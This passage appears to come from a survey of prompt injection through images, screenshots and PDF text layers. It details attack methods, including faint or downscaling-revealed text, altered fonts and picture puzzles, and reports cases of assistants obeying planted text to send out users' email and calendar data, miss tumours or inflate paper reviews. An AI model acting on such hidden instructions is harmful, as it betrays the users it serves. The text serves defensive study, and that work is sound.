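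The best evidence for the theory comes from an experiment in which researchers trained three open-weight models to follow 12,379 harmless instructions rendered as images. The training data contained no attacks, but afterwards all three models were more likely to follow malicious instructions planted in images, with attack success rates rising by 13 to 19 percentage points. The researchers did not train comparison models on the same instructions as text, so part of the rise may come from extra instruction training in any format.

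There are rival explanations. Models often side with text when a passage and a picture state conflicting facts, which *Words or Vision* (2025) called "blind faith in text". Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, argue that the text often just provides stronger evidence. They describe the model's choice as

*s* = β<sub>T</sub>*e*<sub>T</sub> + β<sub>V</sub>*e*<sub>V</sub> + π<sub>0</sub>

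Here *s* is the logarithm of the odds that the model picks the text's answer over the picture's, and π<sub>0</sub> is its preference before it is given either. The terms *e*<sub>T</sub> and *e*<sub>V</sub> measure how far the text and the picture each shift that preference on their own, with positive values favouring the text's answer. The weights β<sub>T</sub> and β<sub>V</sub> allow for a bias towards one format. If the text is clear enough, a model can pick its answer even when β<sub>V</sub> is larger. With two fitted weights, the formula explained between 69 and 86 per cent of the variation in the preferences of four small open models.

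A weaker signal might also explain why a printed command loses to a written one, but it does not easily explain the permission test, in which Gemini's obedience rose to 100 per cent while the signal from the page stayed the same. Deciding whether to obey a command also involves judging its authority, unlike choosing between two facts.

Sun, Yuan and colleagues (2026) studied a related gap in accuracy in *Reading, Not Thinking*. The models they tested gave replies 5 to 19 times shorter when a problem came as an image than as text, and often skipped the working. A model that does less with images in general might also follow fewer of the commands in them. Light training on the model's own written reasoning closed the accuracy gap, so this difference isn't permanent either.

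The gap also varies between models. Balakrishnan and colleagues sent 1,000 harmful requests to four models as text and as images. GPT-4o complied with 35.6 per cent of the requests as text and at most 7.7 per cent as images, while Qwen3-VL-4B complied with nearly half in either format. The test measures whether a model refuses its own user, not whether it resists a stranger's instructions, but the results are still a reason not to assume that every model has a gap.

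Companies have good reasons to train the gap away, because people photograph notes and forms, and some agents operate a computer by looking at its screen. Zhang and colleagues expect the gap to be much smaller in models trained for such work. Some safety training could have the same effect. In *Seeing Through Conflicts*, Sansoterra, Zheng and Kumar (2026) trained models on user requests rendered as images, and used the system prompt to tell them to treat any instructions in images as part of the user's input. This made the models better at refusing harmful requests that users hide in images. But if an image comes from a stranger, the same rule would give the stranger's instructions the user's authority.

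### Rendering untrusted text as images

Zhang and colleagues used this gap to build a defence called Pictionary. Before the model reads a document or tool result, the application renders the text in black on a white page and sends the model that image. The system prompt, the user's message and the tool descriptions stay as text. Since software usually can't tell which tool results an attacker controls, Pictionary converts all of them. It requires no retraining or filter, and it turns text into images, whereas a document pipeline usually turns images into text.

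The application still has to keep track of which words came from outside. If it has already pasted a transcript into the user's message, Pictionary will treat the transcript as the user's own words and leave it as text.

Fixed attack templates are an easy test, so the researchers also used adaptive attacks, which attackers design or tune against a particular defence. One program learned short additions to existing attacks, and an AI agent searched for complete new ones. Seven human experts also spent 144 hours looking for attacks. The researchers then replayed all the resulting attacks against six models in AgentDojo's banking tasks, and counted a case as a success for the attackers if any attack worked.

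| Model | As text (%) | As an image (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 97.6 | 9.5 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 83.3 | 31.0 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 77.8 | 40.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 19.0 | 16.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 14.3 | 11.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 100.0 | 97.8 |

Rendering worked very well for Claude Haiku 4.5 and did almost nothing for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. The drops in successful attacks on Gemini, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 each amount to about one case, out of at most 45 per model. Rendering helped most with weaker models that were easy to attack through text, and helped little with the two that already resisted most attacks.

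Liu and colleagues found that an attacker who tries up to eight commands from a fixed list can defeat the protection that rendering gives. For Qwen, the gap between the two formats on the append command shrank from 37.37 to 3.33 percentage points, and the format command succeeded on every document in both formats. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite lost most of its protection against the same two commands, while GPT-5-nano kept a clear gap throughout. Attackers who design their own images can do better still. In *Repeat-After-Me*, Chen, Tsai and colleagues (2026) found earlier image attacks weak against leading commercial models, but their own adaptive attack succeeded in 47 per cent of cases on GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 and 85 per cent on Gemini 3.1 Pro.

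Drawing text on small, coarse pages is safer but makes the model's answers less accurate. In Liu and colleagues' tests, enlarging the type from size 20 to 32 made Qwen follow the replacement command more often, by over 25 percentage points, and so did widening the page from 704 to 1,280 pixels. However, the coarsest setting reduced the overlap between Qwen's answers and the correct ones from 48.72 to 42.21 on a 100-point scale.

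Rendering text as images also reduces accuracy where exact characters matter. Zhang and colleagues gave three models real software faults to fix, with every tool result drawn as an image. Claude Haiku 4.5's success rate fell from 66 to 57 per cent and GPT-5.4 mini's from 66 to 56, while Kimi-K2.6's stayed at 65. To edit a file, the agent had to quote the existing code exactly. The share of Haiku's edits that failed because the quoted code didn't match rose from 0.8 to 37.4 per cent. On customer-service tasks, which rarely need such precision, none of the three models lost more than 2.1 points.

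Long numbers cause similar trouble. When asked to copy out pages from AgentDojo, Haiku correctly reproduced 100 per cent of the words containing digits, email addresses or web links from text, but only 92.7 per cent from images. Typical errors included miscounting the zeros in bank account numbers. An accounts agent that reads invoices as images might therefore send a legitimate payment to the wrong account, even if it resists a planted instruction.

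Models can also become worse at combining information when they read it from images. In Liu and colleagues' study, Qwen's score on questions that required two separate passages fell from 59.22 for text to 36.71 for images, although four of the other five models lost little or nothing. Zhang and colleagues found that rendering every tool result as an image raised the cost of a task by about 26 to 55 per cent.

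Pictionary does not help with material that is already an image, because the defence works by putting text into an image and the planted words are already in one. For a scanned invoice, the equivalent is to give the model the scan and skip the OCR step. An application that converts the scan to text first loses any protection the modality gap would have provided, and that protection is large for some models and commands. But a model reading the image may get the account number wrong, which is a good reason to have the transcript too.

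One option is to send the model both the original input and the transcript, with the transcript marked as untrusted. Chen and colleagues tested this on their own attack images, placing a warning before and after the OCR text not to follow instructions in it. The attack success rate fell from 47 to 21 per cent for GPT-5.5, from 47 to 6 for Claude Opus 4.7 and from 85 to 5 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The attackers had not adapted to this defence, so it would probably protect less well against attackers who had. Chen and colleagues also did not test the same transcript without the warning, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the warning. A cascaded pipeline can't send both, because its language model reads only text.

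## Instructions read out of pictures and screenshots

Before a model reads an image, an application captures or receives the file, usually resizes it, converts it to text or image tokens, and adds the result to the prompt. Each of these steps can leave the model with words that the user never saw.

### Faint text in a Comet screenshot

Comet, a web browser from the AI company Perplexity, has a built-in assistant that can open pages and act in accounts where the user is signed in. Users can also screenshot a page and ask the assistant about it. *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots* (Chaikin and Sahib, October 2025) describes an attack on this feature. Chaikin and Sahib work for Brave, which makes a competing browser.

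An attacker puts an image on a web page with instructions written inside it in pale blue on a yellow background, too faint for most people to notice. When a user takes a screenshot and asks a question about it, the model receives the hidden text along with the question, and the assistant follows the instructions. Willison's post *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots* describes a demonstration by Brave in which the user asked only who the author was. The assistant opened the user's Perplexity account page, found an email address there and sent it to an outside website.

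Chaikin and Sahib suspected that Comet used OCR but could not confirm it because the browser's source code is not public. They also wrote that Comet passed the text to the model without distinguishing it from the user's question, which they presumably inferred from the assistant's behaviour. A native multimodal model could have read the faint words from the pixels, without OCR, and followed them.

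The right fix depends on how the text reached the model. If Comet pasted OCR output next to the question, Perplexity could label that text as untrusted. If the model read the pixels directly, the words already arrived as part of an image, and Perplexity would have to train the model to ignore them or limit what the assistant can do after looking at a web page.

Brave reported the flaw on 1 October 2025 and published it on 21 October. Its post doesn't mention a fix, and Willison noted that it was unclear whether Perplexity had made one. PPC Land's *Comet browser faces multiple security vulnerabilities from prompt injection* quotes Perplexity's head of communications as saying "This vulnerability is fixed", but the quote is about a different flaw, which Brave disclosed in August.

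Before Comet's launch, Perplexity hired the security firm Trail of Bits to look for such problems by attacking the assistant, according to the firm's *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* (2026). In April 2025, the firm used text on web pages to make the assistant send a user's Gmail messages to an outside server. One of its four techniques was to format the text like a message from the user. Perplexity's security lead said the audit helped the company close these gaps before launch. The later screenshot attack shows that a fix for page text doesn't necessarily cover images.

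Chaikin and Sahib recommend that browsers open websites or read emails only when the user explicitly asks. This rule would have stopped the demonstration, since a question about an author is not a request to open an account page. The rule doesn't depend on how the faint text reached the model.

### Text that appears when an image shrinks

In the Comet attack, a user with sharp eyes could have found the text in the image. Trail of Bits' *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025) describes images whose text becomes readable only after the application shrinks them.

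Applications shrink large images to save computing power or to meet a size limit. One common method, bicubic interpolation, calculates the brightness of each new pixel from a block of 16 old ones:

*y* = *w*<sub>1</sub>*x*<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub>*x*<sub>2</sub> + … + *w*<sub>16</sub>*x*<sub>16</sub>

Here *y* is the new brightness, each *x* is the brightness of an old pixel, and each *w* is a weight set by the method. The weights are unequal, so a few of the old pixels largely determine the result. An attacker who knows the weights can alter mainly those pixels, so that the full-size picture looks almost unchanged but the small version shows words.

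Trail of Bits used this method against Gemini CLI, Google's command-line assistant. A user uploaded a harmless-looking image, and the assistant sent data from the user's Google Calendar to the attacker's email address. The attack also depended on a default setting that let the assistant make any tool call through Zapier, a service that links applications, without asking the user.

The firm demonstrated image-scaling attacks on five other Google and third-party products, including Gemini's web interface and Google Assistant on an Android phone. In Vertex AI Studio, Google's tool for developers, the screen showed the full-size image while the model received the small one. The demonstrations show that the attack is possible but not how often it works. The attacker has to work out how each product shrinks images, because software libraries implement the same method differently.

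Trail of Bits advises developers to limit the size of uploads instead of shrinking them, and to show users exactly what the model will receive. A preview helps only if someone looks at it, and there may be nobody watching when an agent collects images from web pages by itself. If an application does shrink images, any check for visible text that goes into a provenance record has to use the resized image, because otherwise the record describes a different picture from the one the model reads.

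### Hidden text in medical images

Hospitals receive many scans from outside, for example on discs from other radiologists, so someone could tamper with an image before it arrives. In *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025) asked four models to describe images from 18 patients with confirmed cancers, including liver scans, skin photographs, endoscopy images and tissue slides. In 594 attack trials, they added an instruction to report that the organ looked healthy.

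A doctor then checked whether each answer mentioned the lesion. GPT-4o missed it in 22 per cent of trials with clean images and in 89 per cent of trials with the planted instruction. The miss rate rose from 17 to 57 per cent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 35 to 70 per cent for Claude 3 Opus, and from 41 to 92 per cent for Reka Core.

The higher figures combine results for instructions typed in the prompt, printed in the scan and printed in another image sent just before it, so they don't isolate the effect of text in a scan. Instructions in the earlier image had less effect overall. Clusmann and colleagues also define the attack success rate as the increase in missed lesions compared with clean images, so their 67 per cent for GPT-4o is not directly comparable with rates from studies that count every trial in which a model follows the instruction.

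Text hidden from people still affected some models. Near-black text on a black background was about as harmful as clear text for GPT-4o and Reka Core, but it worked less well on the Claude models. Claude 3 Opus missed 69 per cent of lesions when the text was clear and 14 per cent when it was faint. The lower figure is below its miss rate on clean images, so the faint text probably had no effect.

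The researchers tried adding a reminder to behave ethically and having a second copy of the model check the first copy's answer for signs of tampering. Only the reminder worked, and only for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, where the attack success rate fell from 64.8 to 27.8 per cent. The second copy received the same tampered image, so it was exposed to the same instruction.

These models date from 2024, but newer ones also make mistakes when someone adds text to a medical image. In *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support*, Zhang, Qadir and colleagues (2026) added misleading text to 100 clips of surgical video. When the text stayed on screen throughout, the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 80 to 50 per cent, and that of OpenAI's o4-mini-high from 65 to 24 per cent. Text shown only near the beginning or end reduced Gemini's accuracy to 71 or 73 per cent.

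In one part of the study, Zhang, Qadir and colleagues used false statements instead of commands, for example that there was no bleeding. In a test of only ten clips, a statement disguised as information from the medical device misled o4-mini-high as much as the obvious version did. A rule against following instructions in images wouldn't cover this attack, because a false label gives no instruction. The application would also have to know whether the label came from the device.

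### Small, tilted and blurred text

Balakrishnan and colleagues also varied the text quality in their tests of harmful requests printed as images. The table shows how often each model complied.

| Text in the image | GPT-4o (%) | Claude Sonnet 4.5 (%) | Mistral-Large-3 (%) | Qwen3-VL-4B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6-pixel type | 0.3 | 1.2 | 15.0 | 23.9 |
| 10-pixel type | 6.4 | 21.6 | 73.5 | 43.1 |
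| 20-pixel type | 6.0 | 18.0 | 74.5 | 43.4 |
| 20-pixel type, half contrast | 7.6 | 14.9 | 75.4 | 41.7 |
| 20-pixel type, rotated 30° | 6.1 | 8.3 | 37.7 | 24.9 |
| 20-pixel type, heavy blur | 2.7 | 0.7 | 26.7 | 25.2 |

Type size hardly mattered above about 10 pixels, and halving the contrast also made little difference. Rotation roughly halved compliance for Claude and Mistral and cut it by 43 per cent for Qwen, but did not affect GPT-4o. A second set of results for plain 20-pixel type differed from the set in the table by up to 4.8 percentage points, so small gaps in the table may be noise.

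The researchers also looked for a way to predict which images would get models to comply. They used an embedding model, which turns text and images into lists of numbers, with similar lists for items with similar meanings. The closer an image's list was to that of the text printed in it, the more often the models complied. Across the twelve type sizes, the correlation between distance and compliance ranged from −0.71 to −0.93. Much of this correlation probably comes from the smallest sizes, because compliance barely changed from 10 pixels upwards. The measure may be better at detecting whether a model can read an image than at ranking the danger of readable ones.

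These tests measure refusal of a user's harmful requests, so GPT-4o's low rates don't mean it had trouble reading. The drop at 6 pixels is still evidence of where reading begins to fail.

Because of this threshold, OCR software and a native model can read different text from the same document. On the scanned invoice described earlier, the 4-point sentence about bank details is about 17 pixels high. If the application shrinks the page from 3,508 to 1,024 pixels in height, that sentence becomes about 5 pixels high, while the 11-point total is still about 13. A native model would probably read the total and often miss the sentence. OCR software working on the original scan could read both and pass both on as text. But shrinking isn't a reliable defence, since Qwen still complied with almost a quarter of the requests in 6-pixel type.

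### Agents that work from screenshots

Some agents operate a website or a whole computer by looking at the screen. *SnapGuard* (2026) describes a web agent that receives the user's task, a history of its earlier steps and a screenshot of the current page. It chooses an action, such as clicking a button, and then receives a new screenshot. Each screenshot can include adverts, emails and chat messages written by strangers.

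*VPI-Bench* (Cao, Lim and colleagues, 2025) contains 306 test cases built on copies of familiar websites and services. In each, a user gives an agent an ordinary task, and a pop-up, chat message or email contains an instruction to do something else, such as delete a file or upload private information. A person could easily notice most of these attacks, but the researchers assumed that nobody was watching. Three language models judged whether the agent had completed the attacker's task, and their majority verdict matched human judgements 95 per cent of the time.

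The benchmark covers agents that work only in a browser and agents that control a whole computer. The browser agents carried out almost every attack on some sites, but they could also read the planted text in the page's HTML, so their results don't isolate the effect of the screenshot. The agents that controlled a whole computer relied on screenshots, and the table gives their attack success rates.

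| Where the instruction appeared | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (%) | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Pop-up on a shopping site | 4.4 | 31.7 |
| Pop-up on a travel site | 12.2 | 36.7 |
| Pop-up on a news site | 0.0 | 16.7 |
| Chat message | 51.3 | 46.2 |
| Email | 44.9 | 37.2 |

The newer model was far easier to fool with pop-ups. Both models were vulnerable to messages, possibly because people often use chat and email to ask each other to do things. Claude 3.5 Sonnet recognised the attack 64.4 per cent of the time on the travel site, but both models recognised it less than 16 per cent of the time on email.

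An attack also worked better when it resembled the user's task. Gemini 2.5 Pro, tested as a browser agent, attempted the attacker's task in 96.67 per cent of cases when the user had asked it to reply to emails, but in only 16.67 per cent when the user had asked for a summary. The accounts agent described earlier is exposed for the same reason. Adding a warning to the system prompt had no consistent effect on any of the agents tested.

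*MIRAGE* (2026) extended these results to phones by placing instructions in the kind of content that users post in apps. All five agents tested were vulnerable across ten apps, but the study looked at only a single step, so it doesn't show whether the agents would have gone on to cause harm.

*AgentHijack* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested 600 cases in which small patches were added to screenshots, optimised to make open computer-use agents issue commands. To succeed fully, an attack had to change the model's output, pass through the software that converts that output into an action, and change something on the computer. The success rate was 84.5 per cent at the first stage measured, 47.0 per cent at the second and 20.3 per cent for the whole chain. Testing only the model's reply can therefore greatly overstate how often an attack causes harm, although one success in five is still a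 high rate for an agent with access to someone's files.

Developers' own tests suggest progress. PPC Land reports that Anthropic tested its browser extension against 123 attacks in August 2025, and that 23.6 per cent succeeded without safeguards and 11.2 per cent with them. In June 2026, Anthropic said that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result so far on a prompt injection benchmark from the security company Gray Swan. The model scored between two earlier models on computer-use safety tests.

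Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, reports that the model performed as well as or better than Claude Opus 5 on every prompt injection test in the document. It also reports that Opus 5.5 is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions. These comparisons suggest that newer models are harder to attack than those tested in VPI-Bench, but they do not show how often attacks through screenshots still work.

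### What an OCR scan misses

One defence is to run OCR on every incoming image and block those that contain suspicious text. This can catch plainly printed commands, but it relies on the OCR software and the model reading the same words.

In July 2026, DeepKeep, which sells AI security products, reported an attack it named InkJect, which breaks this assumption. *Visual prompt injection vulnerability bypasses AI guardrails* (Davison, 2026) reports that the attacker puts an image in a public code repository and waits for an agent to fetch it. The text in the image is either nearly invisible, such as white on white, or too distorted for OCR but still readable by the model. In one test, a developer asked for a simple information page, and the model also added a login system with administrator credentials that the attacker could use.

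*Пустая на вид картинка — полноценная команда для ИИ* (Antipov, 2026) reports DeepKeep's claim that both versions worked on GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.5, although the models would have refused the same commands as text. This reverses the usual modality gap, which GPT-5.4 mini also showed in the *Render Before Reading* tests.

Both results could be right, since those tests used fixed templates and DeepKeep could choose attacks that worked. But neither news report gives a success rate or the number of attempts, and DeepKeep has a commercial interest in showing that existing defences fail. DeepKeep's result is reasonable evidence that OCR and a model can read an image differently, but weak evidence that images are generally more dangerous than text. Distorting text may also weaken an attack, since rotated text was much less effective on three of the four models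 that Balakrishnan and colleagues tested.

Image scaling creates a similar mismatch, because a scanner that checks the full-size file won't find words that appear only after the image is shrunk. Scanning the resized image solves that problem but doesn't help with text that only the model can read.

Some images convey a command without any words. *Securing Agentic AI* describes how NVIDIA's red team, which attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses, showed models picture puzzles. A model interpreted pictures of a printer, a person waving and a globe as a request for a program that prints "hello world". Other picture sequences led models to produce commands for reading or deleting files. OCR finds no text in such images, so a filter has nothing to check. NVIDIA published demonstrations without success rates, and it's unclear how often an agent would act on a puzzle it came across while doing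 something else. The optimised patches used to attack agents in *AgentHijack* also need not contain readable words.

Even when OCR reads every word correctly, the filter can still miss the attack. Perplexity later published BrowseSafe, a benchmark for attacks hidden in the HTML of web pages. The Decoder reports that the detection rate on it fell to 76 per cent when the attacks used several languages, and that attacks in visible places such as page footers were harder to detect than those in hidden comments. Checking whether a message looks fake doesn't solve this either, because *MIRAGE* found that how realistic a planted message looked did not predict whether it worked.

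NVIDIA recommends checking what the model is about to do, especially before it runs code or opens files. Trail of Bits argues that text in an image should never trigger a sensitive tool call without the user's explicit confirmation. In the Gemini CLI attack, a confirmation request naming the recipient would have given the user a chance to stop the calendar data from being sent, even though the instruction was invisible in the original image.

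## Documents whose stored text differs from the visible page

A person with an image editor can find faint text in an image because it is still made of pixels, but text stored in a PDF or office file may not appear in the page's pixels at all.

### What a document file contains

A PDF stores each page as a set of drawing instructions. These list the characters to draw, with their font, size, colour and coordinates, along with lines, shapes and embedded images. The stored characters make up the text layer, which people rely on when they search a document, copy from it or use a screen reader. The file can also hold comments, descriptions of images for blind readers, and metadata such as a title and author.

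Extracted text can differ from the visible page because a text extractor may ignore the settings that control drawing. *PhantomLint* (Murray, 2025) lists many ways this can happen. Text can be the same colour as the background, too small to notice, underneath an image, outside the visible area of the page or in a layer that is switched off. PDF also has a mode that stores characters without drawing them.

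Fonts can also make the stored text differ from the visible page. A font links each character code to a glyph, the shape that appears on the page, and an altered font can link the code for one letter to the shape of another. A person may then see a copyright notice where a text extractor returns an instruction.

Office files don't store fixed pages. A Word document is a compressed bundle of smaller files, and the word processor lays out the pages when someone opens it. Besides the main text, the bundle can include comments, deleted passages kept as tracked changes, and text marked as hidden. Presentations can have speaker notes, and spreadsheets can have hidden rows.

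### What each kind of reader receives

A text extractor, an OCR program and a native multimodal model can each receive something different from the same PDF.

| Part of the PDF | Text extractor | OCR on an image of the page | Native model given only page images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary printed text | The stored characters | The same words, with some errors | Pixels showing the words |
| White text on white | The stored characters | Nothing | Blank pixels |
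| Text in an altered font | The stored characters | The words a person would read | Pixels showing the words a person would read |
| Words in an embedded photograph | Nothing | The words, if legible | Pixels showing the photograph |
| Comments and image descriptions | Depends on the extractor | Nothing, unless the page displays them | Nothing, unless the page displays them |

In *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications*, Keuper (2025) put a sentence above a paper's title in ordinary black type, in white type and in tiny type. PyMuPDF, a library that extracts text from PDFs, returned all three versions, and ChatGPT could answer questions about all three. Gemini's web service found only the black one. Mistral OCR returned all three when Keuper gave it the PDF, but only the black one when he gave it an image of the page. A product with "OCR" in its name may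 therefore read a file's text layer if it has one.

When developers send a PDF straight to a model, the model often receives both an image of each page and its stored text. According to Anthropic's *PDF support*, its system converts each page to an image and provides the extracted text alongside it. OpenAI's *File inputs* describes the same arrangement for models that accept images. A hidden sentence appears in the text but not in the image. The model could notice the mismatch, but nothing in the text marks the sentence as invisible on the page.

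With some settings and file types, the model receives no page image to compare the text with. One of Amazon's interfaces for Claude sends only extracted text unless the developer turns on citations. Google says that Gemini treats documents other than PDFs as normal text. OpenAI extracts only text from Word and PowerPoint files, and recommends converting them to PDF to preserve charts, which would also give the model page images.

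Some pipelines run both a text extractor and OCR, because a single file can mix typed and scanned pages. Before merging the results, the application has two versions of each page and could find the words that occur in only one. After it merges them into a single string, a sentence that only the extractor found looks the same as the sentences around it. *CrackedPDFs* (Thienpreecha and Subramanian, 2026) points out that what makes such a sentence suspicious is often how it reached the model, not what it says.

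### The quiz with an invisible sixth problem

*The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote* (Howard, 2026) describes a test of two AI assistants, Claude and OpenAI's Codex. Howard and his collaborators made two versions of an algebra quiz that looked identical on the page. Both showed five problems, an ungraded example and an optional challenge. The second version had extra material in its text layer, including a sixth problem, which was an ordinary quadratic equation, and requests for an AI solver to identify itself, deal with a cryptographic signature and repeat a line from *The Shining*. The stored text also reversed the order of two visible questions.

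The experimenters gave both versions of the quiz to each assistant, using a new session each time and the same neutral request for a complete worked answer sheet. With the ordinary quiz, both assistants solved the five problems and the challenge. With the altered quiz, both also solved the sixth problem correctly.

Neither assistant acted on the more conspicuous additions. Neither repeated the film line, complied with the signature request or visibly answered the question about its identity, and both kept the questions in their printed order. Codex acknowledged that the sixth problem was not part of the visible quiz, then wrote that "Embedded AI-directed notes are treated as document content, not instructions". Claude said it had included the sixth problem for completeness.

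Howard argues that planted text can change an agent's understanding of its task without looking hostile. The sixth problem looked like part of the assignment, and the user had asked for a complete answer sheet. It contained no instruction to ignore the user or reveal a secret. It would probably pass the instruction hierarchy's test, because it agrees with the user's aims. An invisible extra charge in a supplier's PDF could work the same way on an accounts agent told to pay everything on the invoice.

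The experiment consists of four answer sheets, one for each combination of assistant and version, so it can't establish a failure rate. Howard also didn't control how either product processed the PDF. Both assistants disclosed that the problem was not on the printed page, which would let a teacher strike it out. Disclosure would be less useful if an agent had already made a payment.

### Hidden instructions to reviewers

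The best-documented cases of hidden text come from scientific publishing, where some reviewers paste manuscripts into a chatbot and ask for a review. In July 2025, *Nikkei Asia* reported that authors had hidden instructions to such chatbots in papers on the preprint server arXiv. Lin (2025), in *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, found 18 papers with instructions in white or microscopic type. In ten papers, the instruction was to write a positive review, in three it was to recommend acceptance, and in two it was to do both. The other three contained an outline for the whole review, with strengths to praise and only trivial weaknesses to mention.

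Lin treats 18 as a minimum, because he searched for known phrases and authors can remove the text before they post a paper publicly. One author planned to withdraw a manuscript, while another defended the practice as a trap for reviewers who use AI despite a ban. Lin doubts this defence, because a neutral instruction would work just as well as a trap, yet every instruction he found favoured the authors.

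Lin found no cases in published, peer-reviewed papers at that time. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* (2026) reported that there were some by November 2026. The publisher Taylor & Francis retracted a biomechanics journal article after its authors confirmed inserting hidden instructions, according to Tomorrow's Publisher's *Retracted paper exposes how hidden prompts can sway AI peer review* (2026).

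Techdirt, a technology and law site, reported in August 2026 that a plaintiff without a lawyer had hidden instructions in court filings and hid more after being caught. A year earlier, Louisiana judge Scott Schlegel had warned that one side could use a filing's text layer to guide a court's AI assistant without the judge seeing it.

How well these instructions work depends heavily on the model. Keuper asked ten models to review 1,000 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference. He began the user's message with a sentence that called the paper good or bad and asked for matching scores, and put the converted paper directly after it. GPT-5-mini rated 54 per cent of papers favourably without the sentence, 100 per cent with the positive version and none with the negative one. Gemini 2.5 Pro favoured 94 per cent without the sentence, so the positive version could add little, but the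 negative one reduced the figure to zero. Human reviewers had favoured 43 per cent.

Three of the models barely reacted to either sentence, but they also gave ratings outside the permitted scale in more than half of their reviews. They may have ignored the planted sentence only because they follow instructions poorly in general. The test also put the sentence in the user's message, where a model has most reason to obey it, so it measures what happens when an application pastes a document there.

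Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, used an altered font to hide an instruction in 898 papers and tested 12 models. Of the papers it had rated below 8 out of 10 without the instruction, Gemini 3 Flash raised its score for 76 per cent and gave 71 per cent a score of 8 or above. GPT-5.4 raised its score for 9.5 per cent and gave only 1.8 per cent a score of 8 or above. Claude Haiku 4.5 raised its score for between 9 and 13 per cent, depending on the conference. Gemini's web service missed hidden text in Keuper's parsing test, so the high rates for Gemini models here presumably mean that they received extracted text.

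*LLM-as-a-Reviewer* seems to conflict with *Does AI Reviewer See the Full Picture?* (2026), which found that larger and stronger models were often easier to manipulate because they follow instructions better. Both findings could be true if following instructions well makes a model easier to manipulate until its developer trains it to ignore instructions in documents. Neither study tests that explanation directly.

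The instructions that real authors used may not always have helped them. In *Publish to Perish*, Collu, Salviati and colleagues (2025) hid one such instruction in two rejected papers and asked GPT-4o for five reviews of each. The average score rose from 8.3 to 8.7 for one paper and stayed at 8 for the other, and the model still listed weaknesses. This is weak evidence that the original wording is harmless, because the test covered only two papers and both already scored highly. Instructions that the researchers wrote themselves were much more effective.

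### Conferences that hide text themselves

In 2026, the machine-learning conference ICML used the same mechanism to catch reviewers who had agreed not to use language models but did so anyway. The organisers hid an instruction in every submitted PDF telling a model to include two particular phrases in its review (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*, 2026). They adapted the method from *Detecting LLM-Generated Peer Reviews* (2025).

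Software picked each paper's two phrases at random from a list of 170,000, which gives more than 14 billion possible pairs, so a human reviewer is extremely unlikely to write both by chance. Agarwal and colleagues put the probability of wrongly flagging even one review at 0.0001. Someone also checked every match by hand in case the reviewer had only mentioned the hidden text.

The organisers found that 506 people had written 795 reviews that broke the ban, about 1 per cent of all reviews. They rejected 497 papers linked to 398 of those reviewers, who were reviewing as a condition of submitting work to the conference. In tests before the deadline, most models had followed the hidden instruction more than 80 per cent of the time.

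The method catches only careless use, such as uploading the PDF and copying the reply. In an anonymous survey after the conference, 22.5 per cent of reviewers under the ban said they had used a language model (Dudík, 2026, *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*). That figure counts reviewers rather than reviews, and only those who chose to answer, so it isn't directly comparable with the 1 per cent. It still suggests that the hidden text missed a lot of language model use.

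NeurIPS, another large conference, also hid text in its 2026 submissions, according to The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026). Sören Auer, one of the reviewers, converted a PDF to Word, which made the hidden text visible. He assumed that the authors had planted it and rejected their paper, then reversed his decision after finding hidden text in a second paper. He could tell from the file that someone had hidden an instruction but not who, so he would have needed a record of the text's origin, not just its visibility, to avoid the mistake.

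### Comparing the stored text with the page

Software can compare a document's text layer with the visible page by rendering the page as an image, running OCR on it and looking for stored words that the OCR program didn't find. It must do this while it still has the file, because a plain string doesn't show where on the page each passage belongs.

Murray built this check into a tool called PhantomLint, which handles PDFs and web pages. It first looks through the stored text for passages similar to a list of ten suspicious phrases. For each match, it finds the smallest area of the page that holds the surrounding block of text, renders that area and runs OCR on it. If *T* is the set of words stored in the block, *V* the words that OCR reads there and *S* the words in the suspicious passage, the tool reports

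*S* ∩ (*T* − *V*)

PhantomLint flags words that are both suspicious and missing from the visible page. It checks only a small area for each match because the same words may appear legitimately elsewhere on the page, as they do in a paper about prompt injection. The check doesn't depend on how someone hid the text. PhantomLint found the planted text in all 26 test documents that Murray made, which covered nine hiding methods.

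Murray then ran it on 3,257 papers accepted by ICML in 2025. It wrongly flagged three because of OCR errors, a false alarm rate of about 0.09 per cent. It also found the hidden instructions in all 113 real documents that contained them, mostly CVs and preprints, and did not flag any of six documents where the instructions were visible.

The perfect score on real documents probably overstates how well PhantomLint works. Murray found most of those documents by searching the web for phrases known from earlier cases, and PhantomLint's list contains similar phrases. The list covers reviews, hiring and ignoring earlier instructions, so PhantomLint would probably have skipped Howard's sixth problem without running OCR on it. It would probably miss an invisible extra charge on an invoice for the same reason. A developer could drop the list and compare every block, but then any OCR error could cause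 a false alarm. PhantomLint is also slow, taking an average of 68 seconds per ICML paper on a laptop.

Thienpreecha and Subramanian tested a detector that combines a PDF's extracted text with evidence from its drawing commands, such as white text or text placed off the page. On test PDFs they generated themselves, it caught 971 of 973 planted instructions and wrongly flagged 78 of 1,946 harmless files. Meta's PromptGuard filter, which received only the extracted text, caught about a quarter of the planted instructions.

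Detectors that used only the drawing instructions did much worse than the combined detector. A text-only detector got a perfect score, but partly by recognising markers that the researchers' own software had left in the files. The combined detector did worse than chance at ranking files when the researchers left out of its training the attacks that spread the planted message across the text as an acrostic. All the files were artificial, and the study did not cover scans or adaptive attacks.

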